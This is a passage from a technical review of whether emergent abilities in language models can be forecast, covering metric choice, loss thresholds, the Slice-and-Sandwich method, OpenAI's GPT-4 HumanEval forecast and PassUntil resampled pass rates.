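The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics, because the most common metrics would show most of the jumps even if the choice of metric had no effect. Several of the other 37 appear to have been built for one or a few tasks (such as "gender minority stereotype score" and "targets reached"), so they had few chances to show a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some jumps would arise by luck. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to only 88,000, even if every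 task uses every metric.

Comparing metrics on the same tasks avoids the problem that some are used more often than others. Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored the tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade, using the Brier score instead, and found that the jumps disappeared, although continuous scores have jumped on other tests. Wei and colleagues had seen BLEU and ROUGE jump along with exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these two scores are also harsh, because in simulations they fall steeply when the error rate per token rises from only 5% to 10%. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it counts matching runs of four words and a three-word answer has none.

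To show that a metric alone can produce a jump, the researchers created jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported abrupt transitions. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with network size. When they instead counted how many images had an error below a chosen cutoff, some cutoffs produced a sudden jump. Networks that read handwritten digits also improved gradually, but their scores jumped when an answer counted only if all of six, eight or ten digits were right. These experiments show that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but not how much of any particular jump in a language model it explains.

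### Choosing the score in hindsight

Critics in the forum discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* objected that anyone can straighten a curve after seeing it. If scores follow an increasing function $y = f(x)$ of model size, a researcher can define a new score $f^{-1}(y)$ that rises in a straight line with size. But finding $f$ requires the large models' results, so the line can't be used to predict them. One critic added that the people who chose accuracy for BIG-Bench tasks weren't trying to produce jumps, whereas edit distance and the Brier score were each chosen later, for different kinds of task, to explain away jumps that had already been reported.

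A defender replied that neither score is unnatural. Someone who knew nothing about emergence could easily want to give credit for nearly correct answers, and we may be used to all-or-nothing marks only because we grade people, whose answer probabilities examiners can't see. The defender also proposed applying the same two scores to future benchmarks to test whether progress still looks smooth.

Schaeffer and colleagues have a further defense, since researchers can use the theory to identify scores that vary in proportion to the error rate per token before seeing any curves. The Brier score dates from 1950. Scoring practice has moved toward their approach too, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, where possible, before claiming that an ability is emergent. Researchers can therefore choose the score in advance for new tasks.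 The objection still applies to treating the original results as evidence of foresight, because all four GPT-3 models were available from the start.

### Exact answers and the missing date

Wei insisted that users need the exact answer. He also rejected the defense that sharpness comes from testing too few model sizes. Even if the curve would look smooth with enough sizes in between, he argued, a forecaster who has only the flat points still can't extrapolate the rise. One forum commenter similarly objected that nobody knows at what loss a model can develop novel pathogens. A Stanford slide deck about the study, the ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), questions whether many abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probability.

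Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no studies on whether people's judgments of quality have a threshold. Their better reply to Wei is the larger test set, which showed improvement in small models even under exact match. With enough test questions, a forecaster can therefore extrapolate from nonzero scores on the right metric.

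Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the study doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". Schaeffer and colleagues partly address which metrics, since they argue that jumps should appear under scores with a cutoff and under all-or-nothing scores on long answers, but they offer no method for predicting when. Koyejo, the senior author, said the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for", but the study supports this only with smooth curves and doesn't forecast the timing or size of any jump. Even a good loss forecast might not be enough, according to the blog Windows on Theory, because developers might predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the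 compute could not.

Chance may also limit how precisely anyone can predict when an ability will appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports tests on groups of Pythia models that were the same size but trained from different random seeds. At smaller sizes, some models never learned a simple repetition task, while all ten models at each of 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Models learned the same ability at different points in training, though larger ones learned it earlier on average. Each test was a single question, scored by whether the model's top choice was right, so some of this variation would average out over a full benchmark. For one narrow ability, a forecaster may be able to give only a range of sizes, or the probability that a model of a given size will have it.

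## Multiple-choice tests where continuous scores jumped or first got worse

Schaeffer and colleagues made the jumps disappear on several BIG-Bench tasks by replacing right-or-wrong grading with the Brier score. Two later studies applied similar scores to larger, exam-style tests, using models from 2024 or earlier. In one, the continuous scores jumped at the same point as accuracy. In the other, scores on the hardest questions got worse as models grew, then improved.

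### How guessing hides small gains

Both studies rely mainly on MMLU, whose test set has 14,042 questions with four options each. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.25 + 0.75k$$

On a test of this length, guessing gives a score with a standard error of about 0.37 percentage points. A model that has learned 1% of the answers scores 25.75% on average, about two standard errors above chance. A model that has learned 0.1% averages 25.075%, and the test would need about 1.3 million questions to put that score two standard errors above chance. If the same questions required written answers that are nearly impossible to guess, the second model would get about 14 right, while a model that knew nothing would get none.

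The probability a model gives the correct option should avoid most of this noise, because it doesn't depend on lucky guesses. If the model gives each option 25% whenever it doesn't know the answer, its average probability on the correct option is also $0.25 + 0.75k$. If that average stays at 25% across many model sizes, either the models are learning nothing about the test or their gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Small gains are easy to cancel. For example, a model that knows 5% of the answers but favors a particular wrong option on another 15% scores exactly 25%, because it loses the quarter of those questions it would have guessed correctly.

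### Three scores that turned at the same loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on a 4:1 mixture of English and Chinese. The two smaller models were trained on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, training used about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$, $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ and $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, respectively. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on 12 benchmarks.

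Du and colleagues plotted the results against pre-training loss, which is the model's loss on the general text it trains on. On each benchmark, the three model sizes fell on roughly one curve. On most benchmarks, they did not when plotted against compute. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. Scores on the other four, which were MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and the math word problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese translation, stayed at chance in all three models until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, using up to about $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP each, and all of them finished close to chance on these four benchmarks.

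To test whether grading caused the flat stretch, Du and colleagues re-scored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. Their Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the four options and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Accuracy and both continuous scores began to improve when the loss fell below the threshold. They concluded that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

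The Brier score also fell before the threshold, which might look like an early warning. But a model that knows nothing can lower its Brier score by hedging, just as it can lower its loss on right and wrong options alike. If its probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_4$ are unrelated to the answers, and each option is correct equally often, its expected score is

$$0.5 + \sum_{j=1}^{4} p_j^2$$

A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and no checkpoint scored that low before the loss reached the threshold.

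Du and colleagues made the same objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' result on LaMDA. They inferred that the Brier scores had been divided by the number of options, because one of the smallest model's scores would otherwise be implausibly low. Giving every option equal probability would then score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest model did better than that. If the inference is right, the smooth improvement among the smaller models was mostly a move toward spreading probability evenly across the options.

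### What the earlier checkpoints would have forecast

An observer with only the checkpoints whose loss was above 2.2 would have seen no change in accuracy or in the probability of the correct option, and extending either curve would have predicted chance performance at any scale. The Brier score would have been improving, but a careful observer would have expected it to level off at 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. Someone who didn't know that baseline might have extended the curve and forecast real progress, but the same method would have forecast progress on any test where models were only learning to spread probability evenly across the options. The other eight benchmarks were also improving, but their progress didn't indicate when these four would improve.

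The forecast would have been much easier once a small model had crossed the threshold. MMLU scores began to rise at the same loss for all three model sizes, so a developer could have found that loss with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and expected the 32-billion one to improve there too, even though its full run used 18 times as much compute. Du and colleagues did not run this back-test, and it would not have helped before the first model crossed the threshold. The threshold loss of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other model families, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text.

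To turn a threshold in loss into a model size, Du and colleagues use the standard scaling law for a fixed number of training tokens, in which $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss any model could reach and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If an ability appears at loss $\eta$, it appears at size $N_0(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$. Suppose $L_\infty = 1.7$ and $\alpha = 0.3$. If the true threshold is 2.2, an estimate of 2.1 would make the predicted size 2.1 times too large. A small error in the threshold can therefore cause a large error in the predicted size, even when the loss forecasts are good.

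Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied how to forecast a jump from models that all score at chance. They first confirmed that scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, still jumped under a probability-based measure. They then fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, by training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss than models that only saw examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data raised this threshold further. They fitted a curve to the threshold at several amounts of data and extended it down to the handful of examples in a prompt to estimate the loss at which models without fine-tuning would start to succeed.

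On MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and CoLA, a grammar test, the predicted loss thresholds were within 0.1 of the true values, and in some cases the forecast came from models with a quarter of the compute needed. The forecasts were a back-test, since larger OpenLLaMA models had already crossed all four thresholds, and the researchers included no test on which performance stayed at chance. The method extracted information from checkpoints whose ordinary scores were flat, but it isn't a continuous proxy in the usual sense because fine-tuning changes the model.

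### Easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions

An average can also stay flat because gains and losses cancel. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for this in 56 models from about 20 families, including Pythia, OPT and Llama. They measured training compute in orders of magnitude above $10^{21}$ FLOP.

For each question, Wu and Lo divided the probability a model gave the correct option by the total probability it gave all the listed options. If this share is $\hat{p}$, the score is $-(1-\hat{p})^2$, so 0 is perfect and a model that gives four options 25% each scores about −0.56. They measured a question's difficulty by its average score over all models below the compute level where accuracy took off, then sorted the questions by this average and divided them into ten equal groups.

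On MMLU, scores for the easiest questions rose with compute, fell, and then rose steadily, while scores for the hardest questions fell and then rose. Below the threshold, the changes in the two groups roughly cancelled out, and above it both groups improved. Five BIG-Bench tasks showed the pattern to varying degrees, including arithmetic and questions in Persian. The overall continuous score still jumped on MMLU and arithmetic but rose smoothly on the Persian questions.

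A continuous score can fall because a slightly better model gives more probability to a plausible wrong answer. One hard MMLU question asks which features all fresh impact craters on solid surfaces share. The right answer is an option that combines two others, ejecta and raised rims. Pythia with 70 million parameters gave that option a probability of 17%, the 160-million model 2% and the 1-billion model 14%, for scores of −0.69, −0.96 and −0.74. The 160-million model put 82% on ejecta alone, which is true but incomplete. Accuracy on the hardest groups of questions stayed near zero after its initial drop, so the recovery appeared only in the continuous score. GPT-4 reversed a similar decline on the hindsight neglect task, where larger models had done worse.

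Wu and Lo's own example is less convincing. It asks in which direction heat "doesn't flow". Small models gave 29% on average to the option that would be right without the negation and 18% to the right answer, but they also gave 29% to another wrong option. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) offers broader support. It finds that MMLU questions are harder when the best wrong option is more similar to the right one, though features of the options explain only about 7% of the variation in difficulty.

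For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which test error falls, rises as models begin to overfit, and falls again once they are large enough. Their examples also allow a simpler explanation. On the twelve MMLU questions they list as following the two patterns, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model gave its top option an average probability of 44%, the 160-million one 57%, and the 1-billion one 33%. The middle model was the most confident, whether it was right or wrong. If several models below the threshold confidently favor the same options despite low accuracy, sorting questions by the models' average scores will put those they happened to get right in the easy groups and those they got wrong in the hard groups. Their confidence then produces a peak in the easy groups and a trough in the hard ones.

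The examples were chosen to show the pattern, so they can't establish how much of it comes from sorting the questions. The same procedure gave no opposite arcs on three tests where models improved steadily with scale, which counts against sorting as the explanation. But models know many of the answers on those tests, so lucky guesses have less influence on how the questions are grouped. A fairer check would be to sort the questions with half of the models and plot the scores of the other half.

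The early decline also depends on how the score handles probability outside the listed options. When Wu and Lo used the raw probability of the correct option instead of its share of the probability on all listed options, scores on arithmetic and the Persian questions no longer fell at any scale, and their later rise became easier to forecast. But the raw probability was harder to convert into a forecast of accuracy because it tracked accuracy less closely. On the Persian questions, its correlation with accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.88 for the version they preferred.

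### Forecasting from the two trends

Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, which uses only models below the threshold for fitting:

1. Locate the threshold on the accuracy curve and set aside every model above it.
2. Use the remaining models to sort the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds.
3. Fit the continuous score against log compute, using a polynomial of degree 5 for the easy third and degree 2 for the hard third.
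4. Extend both curves past the threshold and average them. The method ignores the medium third, on the assumption that it lies between the other two.
5. Fit a straight line from the continuous score to accuracy, again using only the smaller models, and use it to convert the forecast.
6. Shift the result by a constant so that its average matches the smaller models' average accuracy.

The baseline was a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, fitted directly to the smaller models' accuracy. On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise and the sigmoid missed it. On arithmetic, both predicted a rise, but the sigmoid missed its acceleration. On analogical similarity, the sigmoid forecast flat accuracy, while Slice-and-Sandwich forecast a rise that was somewhat too large. Wu and Lo plot these comparisons without reporting numerical errors, so the size of the misses can only be estimated by eye.

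They also tried a simpler method, Hard-Lift, which uses only the curve for the hard questions and moves it up to meet the average score at the edge of the fitted range. The table gives the lead for each main test, measured from the threshold to about $10^{24}$ FLOP, where the plots end. The leads are based on comparisons between models from different families.

| Test | Models used in the fit | Largest lead | Hard-Lift compared with the sigmoid |
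|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | below $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | about 32 | better |
| Arithmetic | below $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | about 16 | worse |
| Persian questions | below $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | about 5 | better |

Wu and Lo made several choices that depended on knowing the outcome. They set the thresholds by hand from accuracy curves that included the large models, and tested the method only on tasks already known to jump. They also picked the polynomial degrees after seeing the U and inverted-U shapes. A degree-2 curve that has bent upward must keep rising, so the method tends to predict improvement whether or not it occurs. Wu and Lo did not apply the method to any test on which large models stayed at chance, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Berti and colleagues note that its reliance on retrospective data may limit its value on new tasks.

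The forecasts were also sensitive to the polynomial's degree. Degrees 4 and 6 forecast poorly on the hard questions, as did degree 7 on the easy ones. To test whether the rise could be forecast earlier, Wu and Lo also stopped the fit at lower levels of compute, down to about 40% of the threshold on each test. Most of these forecasts still predicted the rise. But on MMLU the standard degree-5 version failed when the fit stopped at 63% of the threshold and worked again when it stopped at 40%, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which of the two to trust.

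The method doesn't yet work for written answers either. On word unscrambling, Wu and Lo found that token edit distance improved at first and then leveled off, barely separated easy questions from hard ones, and tracked exact match poorly. A string-similarity score did separate them, but it also gave poor estimates of exact match.

### Later evidence for and against

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the idea of a fixed loss threshold in a toy setting. The study trained small models to recall and continue sequences that had appeared earlier in their input. Larger models acquired each ability after fewer training examples, but models of every size acquired it at about the same loss. According to Berti and colleagues' summary, a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and found that models abruptly began to learn the biographical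 facts above a certain size. The jump appeared in validation loss, a continuous score.

In a 2025 study described by Berti and colleagues, Elhady and colleagues continued training Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Basque, either alone or mixed with 20% English text. The two versions ended with nearly the same loss on Basque text, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. The mixed version's scores jumped by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version made no such jump. This doesn't directly contradict Du and colleagues, who claimed only that loss predicts performance for a fixed body of training text. But it means a developer who changes the training data can't reuse an old loss threshold.

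A continuous proxy had modest success in the same experiment. In the Basque-only model, the gap between the likelihoods of right and wrong answers began to shrink almost immediately, while the effect on accuracy appeared only around step 3,000. The model was losing an ability rather than gaining one, but a forecaster could look for a widening gap as an early sign of a gain.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, question whether there is a single threshold. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reset their final layers, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. With 10% MMLU data, the smaller model ended in one of two groups, one near 0% accuracy and the other at 25% or above. The larger model consistently reached about 25% or more. The two groups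 also appeared in the loss on the answers, so they were not an artifact of scoring by accuracy.

These models could score near 0% on a four-option test because they had to produce an answer in the right format, and many never did. Part of the jump on MMLU therefore comes from models learning to reply with a valid option, which alone raises accuracy only to the guessing rate. Zhao and colleagues give another reason for U-shaped curves. On a synthetic counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the average among successful runs kept improving. Wu and Lo had only one run of each model, so they could not separate these two effects.

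Sun and Wang, also in 2025, analyzed a much larger sample of models, 1,186 from a public leaderboard on MMLU and five other tests, and 4,569 on six harder ones. According to Berti and colleagues, none of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size, and many curves were U-shaped or wavy. This is weak evidence against the thresholds Du and colleagues saw within one training recipe, because pooling so many families would blur jumps that occur at a different size in each. It does suggest that fitting a single curve to mixed families, as Wu and Lo did, may produce bends that come from differences between recipes.

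## GPT-4's coding score, forecast before training ended

The forecasters in the studies so far already had the larger models' results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known exception. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI fixed a forecast of how often it would solve a set of programming problems, using only information from before the run began. This counts as a registered forecast, but OpenAI published it together with the result in March 2023, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the timing.

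### Two forecasts with different leads

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's loss, a measure of how well it predicts the next token, on OpenAI's internal codebase, which was kept out of the training data. The coding forecast was of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A model writes a function for each problem, and the function passes if it gives the right results on a set of tests.

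| | Loss forecast | Coding forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | loss on the internal codebase | mean log pass rate on HumanEval problems |
| Curve fitted to smaller models | $aC^{b} + c$ | $\alpha C^{-k}$ |
| Lead | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| When OpenAI fixed it | shortly after the run started | before the run ended |

Here $C$ is training compute and the other letters are constants. OpenAI reports that the fitted curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". Wei's challenge was to forecast a large model's loss and then convert it into a task score. OpenAI instead fitted the pass rate directly to compute, so its success in forecasting the loss is little evidence that it could forecast the coding score.

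The GPT-4 technical report gives different figures for the compute gap between GPT-4 and the smaller models used to forecast its performance. The abstract says the smaller models used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, while a later passage says 1,000 to 10,000 times less. The section on HumanEval says "at most 1,000× less", which taken literally would include models much closer to GPT-4. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, clarifies that the gap was 1,000 times for HumanEval and 10,000 times for the loss. Some later work mixes up the two figures. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) credits OpenAI with predicting task performance from less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, which is the figure for the loss.

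Even a lead of 1,000 is about 30 times the longest lead in Wu and Lo's tests on multiple-choice questions.

### The mean log pass rate

To measure the quantity it forecast, OpenAI needed a resampled pass rate for every problem. Taking the logarithm of each rate and averaging over a set of problems $P$ gives the mean log pass rate, which OpenAI found to follow an approximate power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log \text{pass rate}(C)] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

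This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. OpenAI measured compute relative to GPT-4's, so $C = 1$ for GPT-4 and the forecast is $\alpha$.

In an invented example, a model with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute has a 0.01% pass rate on each problem in a set, and a model with a thousandth has a 1% pass rate. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 9.2 and 4.6, so this value halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Three more halvings, to reach GPT-4's compute, give 0.58, or a pass rate of 56%. Both small models would probably score zero with one attempt at each of 25 problems, but their pass rates, estimated from repeated attempts, would still imply that GPT-4 solves more than half.

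The mean of the log pass rates corresponds to their geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average used for benchmark scores whenever the rates differ between problems. A correct forecast of the mean log pass rate therefore doesn't determine the benchmark score, and neither does a correct forecast of the loss. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, and OpenAI doesn't report having forecast that number.

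### The 15 problems left out

If a small model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero and the logarithm of that rate is minus infinity, which makes the average over all problems useless. OpenAI therefore limited the fit to a set of problems and models in which every model solved every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

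OpenAI plotted the third-easiest group, where it could estimate pass rates accurately for several smaller models, and called the forecast there "very accurate". It says the forecasts for the other five groups did almost as well, with one main exception. Sorting by the smaller models' results was sound because it didn't require knowing GPT-4's. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it chose which group to plot before or after seeing the results of the six forecasts.

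The exclusion matters more than its size suggests. Suppose a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute solves a problem once in a million attempts. If the problem's negative log pass rate halves with each tenfold increase in compute, GPT-4 would solve it 18% of the time. Suppose a second problem needs a technique that no small model has learned at all. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the small model would most likely solve neither, since it has only about a 1% chance of solving the first even once. The forecaster can't tell whether a pass rate is rising steadily but still too low to detect or is truly zero, and can't predict when a true zero will end.

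A jump on these problems would be the hardest kind to foresee, because every small model scores zero on them. Leaving them out was unavoidable, since there was nothing to fit, but it restricted the test to problems where the proxy already gave a signal. The forecast's accuracy is therefore no evidence about abilities that small models never show, which may include some of the dangerous abilities developers would most like to foresee.

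OpenAI hypothesizes that the power law holds for every problem in the dataset. It doesn't report how GPT-4 did on the 15, and this can't be worked out from the overall score. A score of 67.0% is about 110 of the 164 problems. If GPT-4 solved none of the 15, it solved about 74% of the rest, and if it solved all 15, it solved about 64% of the rest, neither of which is implausible.

Requiring at least one success can also distort the fit among the problems that remain. If a small model's true pass rate is 0.001%, 10,000 attempts will include a success only about 10% of the time. When they do, the measured rate is at least 0.01%, ten times the true rate. Keeping only problems with a success therefore overstates the weakest models' pass rates, which flattens the fitted curve and lowers the forecast for the large model. The size of this effect depends on how many attempts OpenAI made, which it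 doesn't disclose.

### The shortfall on the easiest problems

GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group of problems. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the miss or explain it, but the formula may be one reason. The curve for the loss includes a constant $c$, the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The curve for the pass rate has no such constant, so it forecasts that pass rates approach 100% as compute grows. If a few attempts fail for reasons that more compute doesn't fix, such as an ambiguous problem description, the forecast will be too high, starting with the easiest problems.

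Such a miss may hardly matter to a user. A forecast of 99% is four percentage points too high if the result is 95%, but on the scale OpenAI fitted, the result is about five times the forecast (0.051 against 0.010).

A second possible reason is that problems improve at different speeds. Suppose a group has two problems, both with a pass rate of 10% at a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. One improves quickly ($k = 0.5$) and the other slowly ($k = 0.1$). Extending the average trend from that point gives a forecast of 75% for GPT-4's geometric mean, but the true value is 54% because the slow problem lowers the average. OpenAI also notes that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale, which a curve of this form can't represent. Neither effect is specific to easy problems, so they can't fully explain why the easiest group stood out.

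### Hindsight neglect

OpenAI names one ability that remained hard to predict, a task called hindsight neglect that does not involve code. It was a winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, who ran the contest, describe the task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). The prompt gives ten examples of people taking a bet, each labeled with whether the person made the right decision. In these examples, good bets always win money and bad bets always lose it. The final question breaks this pattern. In one version, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5, and he happens to win. The bet was worth −46.70 dollars on average, so he decided badly, but a model that copies the pattern in the examples will say that he decided well.

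Small models guessed, and from about $10^{22}$ FLOP, models fell below chance because they could notice the pattern but not look past it. In OpenAI's plot, accuracy falls with size among its smaller models and then recovers in GPT-4. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have forecast an even lower accuracy for GPT-4.

A continuous score wouldn't have helped forecast this task, because it also got worse as models grew. McKenzie and colleagues scored the task by the loss on the correct answer, after rescaling the probabilities of the two options to sum to one, and awarded prizes to tasks on which scores got worse with size. Wei calls such curves a great example of emergence and doubts that a different metric would make them look predictable.

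*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already found similar reversals in six of the contest's eleven tasks once Google's largest PaLM model was included. A forecaster who knew this could have warned that the decline might end, but not at what scale. Extrapolating the decline would have failed for hindsight neglect, but OpenAI doesn't report registering any forecast for that task.

It is also unclear how much of the recovery came from scale. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback after it had learned to predict text, but McKenzie and colleagues could not establish whether the version in OpenAI's plot had received that training. They also had no compute figure for placing it on their own curves. A family of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had tuned on highly rated answers showed some signs of recovery, while models from Anthropic and DeepMind kept getting worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time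 Compute* (2025), most of the reasoning models tested were nearly perfect on the task.

### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Fortune (2023) quotes Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, who complained that the 98-page paper disclosed "*nothing*" about the training set. The forecast's lead is therefore known only as a ratio. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify that the smaller models were trained the same way as GPT-4, and if they weren't, the forecast was either luckier or more impressive than it looks.

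OpenAI also doesn't report the number of attempts per problem, the fitted values of $\alpha$ and $k$, or an uncertainty range for the prediction. It doesn't name the excluded problems or say whether it tried the same method on other benchmarks and got worse results. It presents HumanEval as one example of a measure it learned to predict. If HumanEval was the best predicted of several, the accuracy of this forecast overstates how well the method works in general. Hu and colleagues complain that OpenAI did not disclose its method, and later in 2023 they tested the same idea openly on much smaller models.

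OpenAI found text matching 25% of the HumanEval problems in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the remaining problems and 67.0% on the full set, so memorized answers probably added little to its overall score. This comparison doesn't show whether memorization affected the forecast, which depends on how the smaller models did on the same problems and whether those models had also seen them in training.

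### After GPT-4

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published a comparable forecast. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was an obvious occasion for one, since the *GPT-4.5 System Card* calls it OpenAI's largest model yet and says it "scales pre-training further".

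OpenAI's staff were less specific about GPT-4.5. Mark Chen of OpenAI told Kantrowitz, who publishes the newsletter Big Technology, that the model "lies at that next order of magnitude" on a predictable trend. He was describing a finished model and named no task or score that could have turned out wrong. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes staff who still regarded the internal codebase as their best test on unseen text. They said that test loss is predictable and that a lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". They did not forecast a task score, which leaves open the step from predicting loss to predicting task performance that the HumanEval exercise had begun to address.

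## PassUntil: forecasting a 2.4-billion-parameter model from resampled pass rates

OpenAI withheld so much that nobody else can repeat its coding forecast. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested the same idea on models they trained themselves in *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities* (2023), and published the model configurations, fitted curves and forecasts alongside the results. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University, presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024, retitled *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their largest model had 2.4 billion parameters and used about 1/440 of GPT-3's training compute, so the findings come from models that were tiny even by 2023 standards.

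### Sampling until a success

The team first ran a pilot on four public models, two from Pythia and two from OPT, with between 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters. One test was Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task in which the model names a film from emojis that tell its plot. All four models scored 0 out of 41 with one random attempt per question. When they had 10,000 attempts and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, they solved between 31 and 39.

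PassUntil, the measure they built on this, doesn't fix the number of attempts in advance. A program grades each attempt as soon as the model produces it, and sampling stops after $r$ successes. If that took $K$ attempts, the estimated pass rate is

$$PU = \frac{r}{K}$$

A question that the model solves one time in five takes about five attempts per success, and one that it solves one time in 10,000 takes about 10,000, so harder questions get more attempts. Hu and colleagues set $r$ to 1 or 2, and capped $K$ at $10^4$ for HumanEval, the Python benchmark OpenAI had used, and at $10^5$ for their other tests. In practice, the cap limits the measure's resolution, which Berti and colleagues describe as theoretically infinite. A question with a true pass rate of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of producing no success in 100,000 attempts, in which case it counts as zero.

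Stopping after a single success makes each estimate noisy, with nine in ten falling between a third of the true pass rate and about 20 times that rate. The estimates are also too high on average, because an early success gives a very large $1/K$. For a question with a true pass rate of 0.1%, $1/K$ averages 0.69%. Waiting for two successes brings the average of $2/K$ down to about 0.2%, still twice the true rate. With $r=1$ the relative bias grows as successes get rarer, so it inflates the smallest models' pass rates by the largest factor and would flatten a curve fitted to them. The 2023 version of the paper calls the measure unbiased, which holds only if the researchers average $K$ over many runs before dividing. The conference version calls it a maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the pass rate that makes the observed count most probable, and such an estimate can be biased.

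It isn't clear how much of this affected the published numbers, because the team may not always have stopped early. They list the pass rates of six models on two HumanEval problems, and every one is a whole multiple of 1/1,600 (e.g. 0.350625 is 561/1,600). That pattern fits a fixed 1,600 attempts per problem rather than stopping after one or two successes.

Sampling is useful even when only one answer is correct, because a model can produce that answer with several token sequences. In GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, three token sequences decode to "123", and the likelihood of one sequence doesn't include the probability of the other two. The team left multiple-choice tests to future research.

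### Why the curve should be straight after two logarithms

The forecast rests on a formula that Hu and colleagues call the task scaling law. They start from the scaling law for loss, and assume that the loss on token $i$ of the correct answer falls with the number of parameters $N$ as $c_i N^{-\alpha_i} + L_{0i}$, where $L_{0i}$ is a remainder that no amount of scale removes. As in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, the pass rate is then roughly the product of the token probabilities:

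$$PU \approx \prod_i \exp\left(-c_i N^{-\alpha_i} - L_{0i}\right)$$

Three assumptions simplify this. One correct answer must be far more probable than all the others, the remainders $L_{0i}$ must be zero (a good enough model would always get the answer), and the loss must fall at the same speed $\alpha$ on every token. With $c = \sum_i c_i$, the product becomes

$$PU(N) = \exp\left(-cN^{-\alpha}\right)$$

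Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives

$$\log(-\log PU) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

This is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on a graph of $\log(-\log PU)$ against $\log N$. A forecaster needs only the line's height and slope, and can estimate both from models that almost never succeed.

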